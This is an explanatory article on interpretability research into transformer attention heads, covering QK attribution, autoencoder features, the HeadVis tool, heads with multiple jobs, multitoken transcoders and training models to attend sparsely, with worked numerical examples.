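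In real language models, they could only test an indirect prediction: if the directions match the features a head uses, a few terms should account for most of its preference for a token. They examined the heads used to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, one to four terms were typically enough to reach a head's relative attention to the token. This number fell during training, and the pattern disappeared when they rotated the directions at random. Results for GPT-2 were similar in most heads. But terms can be negative, so a few large ones can reach the total while many others cancel out. If the terms are 3, 2, −1 and −1, the first alone equals the total of 3, although the other three also affected the score. Researchers also still have to label the directions.

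Several papers from 2026 split the weights into smaller components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found a pair of components, one for queries and one for keys, that appears to contribute to previous-token attention in several heads at once. Explaining each head separately would miss this sharing. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examined the heads that respond to the repeated "John". Removing the components active on "John" significantly reduced these heads' attention to the earlier "John", but the paper found no component specific to "Mary" in the heads that copy that name.

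Contrastive covariance works best when the researcher already has a hypothesis and can construct matching examples. Autoencoder features can reveal a property the researcher hadn't thought of, as in the banana question. Singular vectors are a quick way to narrow down the directions worth examining.

### Labels that people supply

In all these methods, people decide what a direction means. Lee and colleagues define the property before they begin, and note that their definition may not match the units the model uses. In their artificial task, heads often split what the researchers had defined as one property into several independent ones. With autoencoders, people define the feature afterwards, from texts that activate it. A label such as "correct answer" may fit those texts and still be too broad or too narrow. For example, the feature might respond to any option that matches a date mentioned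 earlier.

The features that are easiest to label may also not have the most influence on attention. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if it was tied to a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". They used the weights to calculate how strongly each feature could affect the next layer's attention scores. In most layers of the two Gemma 2 models they studied, semantic features tended to have less influence than the others. The later layers of Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but in its early layers, features tied to input tokens could have more influence than the others. The influence of the two groups overlapped considerably. A feature outside the semantic group might also still have a clear meaning that doesn't correspond to particular words, such as "second item in a list".

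They also removed features that, judging by the weights, should make a query focus on a few keys. Removing one of these typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature at the same position. For features that should attract attention to a key, the effect was at least nine times as large. So a feature can have a predictable effect on attention even if nobody can say what it means. These effect sizes don't apply to ordinary text, because the researchers tested each feature on the text that activated it most strongly.

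A label is more convincing if it predicts the effect of a change. The intervention on "correct answer" provides some evidence of this kind, since the label predicts which option the model should choose after the feature moves. A stricter test would use new questions in which the correct answer differs from other plausible triggers, such as the longest option or the only one that repeats a word from the question.

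### Where the feature came from

When features explain why a head attended to a token, those features also need explaining. The "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" depended on the "first name" and "title before a name" features, which made earlier heads move information from "Aunt". Those two features must come from the tokens themselves or from even earlier layers. In this text, it takes only a few steps to trace the features back to the tokens.

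The chain of explanations can be incomplete, as it was for the multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tried to find out where the "correct answer" feature on 1945 came from. Part of it seemed to come from a feature for 1945 as the end of World War II, and part from "end of World War II" features in the question. But they could not trace how this information had moved between positions, because the error terms hid the inputs. They had shown how the model selects the option it has marked as correct, but how it matched the year to the war remained mostly unexplained.

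Error terms are a problem even when they are small on average. A missing feature may contribute little to a vector's length but still match a head's query closely, so the error in the score can be much larger than the error in the vector. If a score is 5.0 and the labelled pairs add up to 3.7, the missing 1.3 could reverse the order of two candidate tokens one point apart. An explanation should therefore report how much of the score, and of its lead over the main competing token, comes from bias and error terms.

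How far back to trace depends on what the explanation is for. Knowing that the heads respond to the name of an aunt or uncle is enough to predict the effect of changing "Aunt Sally" to "Senator Sally" in the first sentence. Their attention to "Sally" should fall, though their general tendency to attend to names may keep it above zero. But knowing that some heads attend to a "correct answer" feature does little to help predict whether the model will answer a different history question correctly, unless we also know what determines where the model puts that feature.

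## Finding out what a head does across all text

A breakdown of one attention score explains what a head did at one pair of positions in one text. The same head runs on every other text the model processes, and few of those resemble the prompt a researcher used to find it. Multiple-choice questions, for example, are a small part of ordinary text, so a head found by studying them may mostly do something else.

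Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, followed four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad sample of text. HeadVis is also the name of their interactive viewer, which Anthropic released in May 2026. It plots all of a model's heads by measures such as layer or tendency to copy, so that unusual heads stand out. For a chosen head, it displays texts with each token coloured by the largest attention weight that token gives to any position. A researcher can then pick two positions and get a QK attribution, along with a similar breakdown of the head's output into the features it reads at one position and those it writes at the other. Public demonstrations cover all the heads of Gemma 3 1B and some of those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model whose attention outsiders can't usually examine.

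### A head that matches sounds

The researchers began with induction heads, which they found with a simple score. In ordinary text, they paired each token that had occurred before with the token that followed its first occurrence, which is the token a head would attend to for literal copying. A head's score is its average attention weight on these pairs. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers also matched tokens that were only similar. The score misses this looser matching because it counts only exact repeats.

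In a poem, one of the looser heads attended from the end of a second "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm", as any induction head would. But its strongest attention came from "gleam", which had not occurred before. The tokeniser had split "gleam" in two, and the head attended from both pieces to the line break after "dream".

QK attribution showed why. The main query feature stood for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature stood for a line break after an "ee" sound. Although this match was loose, the head's output was ordinary copying, because it picked up the line-break feature and raised the probability of a line break. A test on repeated random tokens, like the one Olsson and colleagues used, would have identified it as an induction head without revealing that it responds to rhyme.

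Other heads matched words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or the first items of two lists. One kind matched family terms, such as "aunt" with "uncle". If the first sentence were "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob", such a head might attend to "Bob" from the second "Aunt".

### A head with three jobs

Anthropic researchers had already studied how the next head, in an early layer, helps work out the length of a line of text. At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, and heads in the previous layer help by counting characters. Luger and colleagues looked at its attention across many texts and found two other behaviours, in both of which it attends between pieces of text that the tokeniser has split. Claude's tokeniser splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends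 between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

These could still be one behaviour if the head's queries and keys were similar in all three cases. To check, the researchers collected the pairs of positions where the head produced its largest outputs and applied principal component analysis to the queries, keys and outputs. This method finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so one can plot each vector as a point. In all three plots, the points formed separate clusters for years, words and line breaks.

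The researchers use such plots to generate hypotheses rather than test them, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. The sample also contained only large outputs, so it might have missed a fourth job that the head does weakly. Still, few of the examples they browsed fell outside the three groups. A stricter test, which nobody has yet run on the line-width head, would replace the head with three simpler ones, each doing one job, and check that together they reproduce its output.

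Researchers call a unit with several unrelated jobs polysemantic. Each unit in an MLP, called a neuron, can only write more or less of one fixed vector. If a neuron responds to both years and line breaks, its output alone doesn't indicate which of the two occurred. An attention head writes a vector that depends on what it attended to, so it can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, which lets later layers distinguish them. It can therefore do several jobs without relying on other heads, though Luger and colleagues haven't established whether this one does.

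The head's multiple jobs also make interventions harder to interpret. If a researcher removes this head to test its part in line breaking and the model's text gets worse, some of the damage could come from the model no longer joining split words properly.

Even within one job, the examples suggested the wrong rule. For the years, QK attribution paired a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for the token "1", and the attention patterns showed the same link. Both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers didn't discover the mistake until they systematically varied the year in the same prompt. The head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, and they offer no explanation for the cutoff.

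### A head that selects relevant content

Kamath and colleagues found the third head in 2025 using multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the option that carries the "correct answer" feature. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Its attention patterns were hard to interpret, which Luger and colleagues find typical of heads in the middle layers. The plots of its queries, keys and outputs each showed a single cloud with no clusters.

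The breakdowns into features were more informative. In every example the researchers examined, the head copied whatever information was at the position it attended to. The keys contained a feature that marked some content as relevant, and the queries contained a feature for being about to produce that kind of content. The examples included multiple-choice questions, code that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers concluded that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

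But each of these texts activated different features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurred with the key feature for sentiment. So the head might have one general rule, or many separate rules that happen to look alike.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature's direction by the head's key matrix $W_K$ and did the same with other features. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here is how two unrelated features can become nearly the same to a head, with invented numbers:

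$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 2 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (1, 0)\,W_K = (2, 0.5), \qquad (0, 1)\,W_K = (2, -0.5)$$

The two features are at right angles, with a similarity of 0, but the keys they produce have a similarity of 0.88. A query of (1, 0) matches both keys equally well.

In the real head, the features closest to "correct answer" were mostly not about multiple choice. They marked relevant content in other kinds of text. In the residual stream, these features were nearly at right angles to each other. The query side showed the same pattern. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the line-width head's job involving years, the closest features were all about years.

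This is fairly good evidence for one general rule. Luger and colleagues lean towards that view but aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the head precise enough to test. "Relevant content" could fit almost any text in which a model repeats something. They could check a more precise description against every text in the sample, or have another model do so, and look for cases that don't fit.

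### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head, also in a middle layer, attended mostly between the names of places, people and sports teams. In the examples below, it linked names that were less closely associated than the alternatives. In a text about basketball, it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks", not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known as a player for the Nets. In sentences the researchers then wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

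For a larger test, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all of them were in a certain country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's queries and keys explain how this works. The researchers put each country and city in a short standard phrase, then computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, leaving what distinguishes one country or city from another.

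| Vectors compared | Country and its own cities | Country and other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key, as the head computes them | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| Residual stream, before the head's matrices | 0.17 | Not given |

The numbers are average cosine similarities. In the residual stream, a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, and the head's matrices reverse this. A foreign city receives the most attention because the country's own cities match the country badly, not because the foreign city matches it especially well. For example, if the country's four cities had scores of −2, the foreign city had a score of 0, and there were no other positions, the foreign city would get a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09.

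The 98% result comes from test sentences that isolated one mechanism, so it doesn't mean that the researchers understand 98% of what the head does. That mechanism explains only part of how the head treats places. When the researchers went back to ordinary text, they found some examples where the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out, and others that had nothing to do with places.

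One example looked like noise at first. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query and a "Zambian" feature in the key at "a". So the head was again linking a country with something that didn't belong to it, although this time the country was the odd one out in the text. The researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the attention to "a" again:

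| Place named in the text | Attention weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The drop for Zambia and Lusaka supports the explanation. But a typical foreign country received a much lower weight than Ivory Coast, so being foreign to the text can't be the only cause of the original 0.87.

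The researchers still had to explain how information about Zambia had reached a word as ordinary as "a". The only earlier word connected with the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. The researchers ranked all the model's heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso", and found an earlier head that attended there and whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features. The position of "a" therefore held information about more than its own word.

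Luger and colleagues broke down one pair of positions at a time, so they could not have detected a rule that depends on several positions at once. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another, by giving the first kind higher scores. They also point out that researchers have focused less on heads that work over long distances, which may matter for how instructions at the start of a conversation affect a model much later.

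### Behaviours spread over several heads

A head that can do three jobs might also share a job with other heads. In that case, an explanation of any single head would be incomplete, however many texts it covered. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments on this question with an 18-layer model.

They trained a substitute for an attention layer, called a multitoken transcoder, with 100,000 features. At each position, it works out how active each feature is, as a sparse autoencoder does. It then moves these activations to later positions, using the attention patterns of the original heads. Each feature has its own mixture of heads:

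$$\text{activation moved to } i = \sum_j \Big(\sum_h w_h\, A^{h}_{ij}\Big)\, z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's activation at position $j$, $A^{h}_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from $i$ to $j$, and $w_h$ is the feature's share for that head. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 at "Sally" and shares of 0.6 and 0.5 for two heads. From a later position, those heads attend to "Sally" with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, respectively. The combined weight is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.68, so an activation of 3 × 0.68 = 2.04 moves to the later position.

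Many of the resulting features were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Several induction features relied on nearly the same mixture of heads, mostly known induction heads. The shares can also be negative, and some features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The researchers don't know what these features are for, but suggest they may detect changes from one token to the next.

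To test whether features need more than one head, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many features active at once to reproduce the layer equally accurately. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for behaviours spread over layers. They trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10 and one on both. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, which suggests that the two layers often carry the same information. The researchers had chosen these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the reduction might be smaller for two layers with less in common.

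The two results made the team more confident that spread-out behaviours exist, but the evidence is indirect. Tying every feature to one head would also work less well if several heads each did an understandable part of a job. A more convincing case would be a behaviour that makes sense only when one looks at several heads together. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that such behaviours exist but had no confirmed example in a real language model.

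### The search for a better unit

For MLPs, researchers have partly solved the problem of units with several jobs. They train a wider substitute layer that reproduces much of what the original layer does, but with units that each respond to one recognisable property. An equivalent for attention would replace the heads with a larger number of simpler ones. The three jobs of the line-width head should then appear as three separate heads.

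Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many more heads to imitate an original attention layer, while penalising complicated heads. Some of the new heads were interpretable, including ones that appeared to perform induction, but the results were messy and the training was hard to improve. The multitoken transcoder avoids part of the problem by reusing the original attention patterns, so it can't explain how those patterns arise.

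The researchers therefore also tried to reconstruct attention patterns from matched pairs of features, one for queries and one for keys. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method reconstructed, and adding more features hardly improved the result. These features were informative, and some matched surnames or syllables that start with a C or a K. But the method did not reproduce the original patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. They suspected that one direction for the query and one for the key was too simple a description of what a head matches.

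The answer-selection head shows why this might be so. If it has one general rule, that rule connects many different query features with many different key features. Splitting it into simple pairs would produce a long list of apparently separate behaviours and hide what they have in common. Luger and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that give each feature a single output direction, which split a behaviour such as copying into a separate feature for each kind of thing copied. They think many behaviours may need only two to six dimensions, but some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Few researchers have experience interpreting units that large.

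### Training models to attend sparsely

Draye and colleagues changed the model instead of looking for better units inside it. As the previous section described, their further training left GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model with less than half a percent of their attention links. A penalty on ordinary attention weights would not have been enough, because the softmax makes weights small but never exactly zero, and many small weights can still carry information. They therefore added a gate $G_{ij}$ to every link, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

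$$P(G_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

In the earlier example, "Sally smiled again", the dot products at "again" were 4, 2 and 0. The gates would open with probabilities of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, so the expected number of open links is 2.36. If only the link to "Sally" opens, the weighted sum of the values is (2.00, 0) instead of (2.09, 0.40). The remaining weight isn't rescaled to one, so a head can write nothing if all its gates close.

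Training reduces the expected number of open links as far as possible without letting the prediction loss exceed a limit:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathbb{E}[\text{open links}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

The limit $\tau$ is slightly above the original model's loss. The software automatically raises the penalty while the loss is below the limit and lowers it when the loss goes above. Draye and colleagues also found it helpful to train the sparse model to match the original model's output probabilities.

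Without the penalty, a small model trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers spread its attention over so many positions that its method of addition was hard to recognise. With the penalty, each digit of the answer attended in the first layer to the two digits to be added, and in the second layer to the carried digit if there was one.

In the language models, the researchers measured how many heads they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy a letter from a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across several standard tasks in both models, including the one about Mary and John, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between positions. The researchers replaced the output of each disabled part with either zero or its average, and for each model reported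 whichever choice gave the smaller circuit, so the exact ratios depend partly on that choice.

The sparse GPT-2 also made it easier to connect features with the heads that link them. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the link from features for "large" to the answer "small", while the original model needed more than forty. The keys of those five heads depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", much as Kamath and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Computing the contributions of all the heads in one graph took minutes instead of hours, because the closed links needed no calculation.

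Attention sinks also largely disappeared. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the start of the text was concentrated in the first three layers and close to zero from the sixth layer on. This fits experiments by Qiu and colleagues, where a different kind of gate also removed most of the sink.

Training on a single Nvidia H100 AI processor took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo. That is affordable for a university group, but the training texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. In a preliminary test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and texts of up to 8,192 tokens, about 0.4% of links remained. The sparse model found hidden facts in long texts about as often as a comparison model trained without the penalty (91.9% versus 91.8% accuracy on one task, and 92.2% versus 92.5% on another).

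A bigger drawback is that the method produces a different model. On two tasks, only about 40% to 50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. For individual links, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. A circuit from the sparse model is a poor guide to what the original does, so the method makes most sense for people willing to use the sparse model itself. Even then, the circuits come from chosen tasks, and a head that looks simple in one task could do other things on other text.

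According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. By December 2026, the team had shifted its priorities substantially, towards safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.
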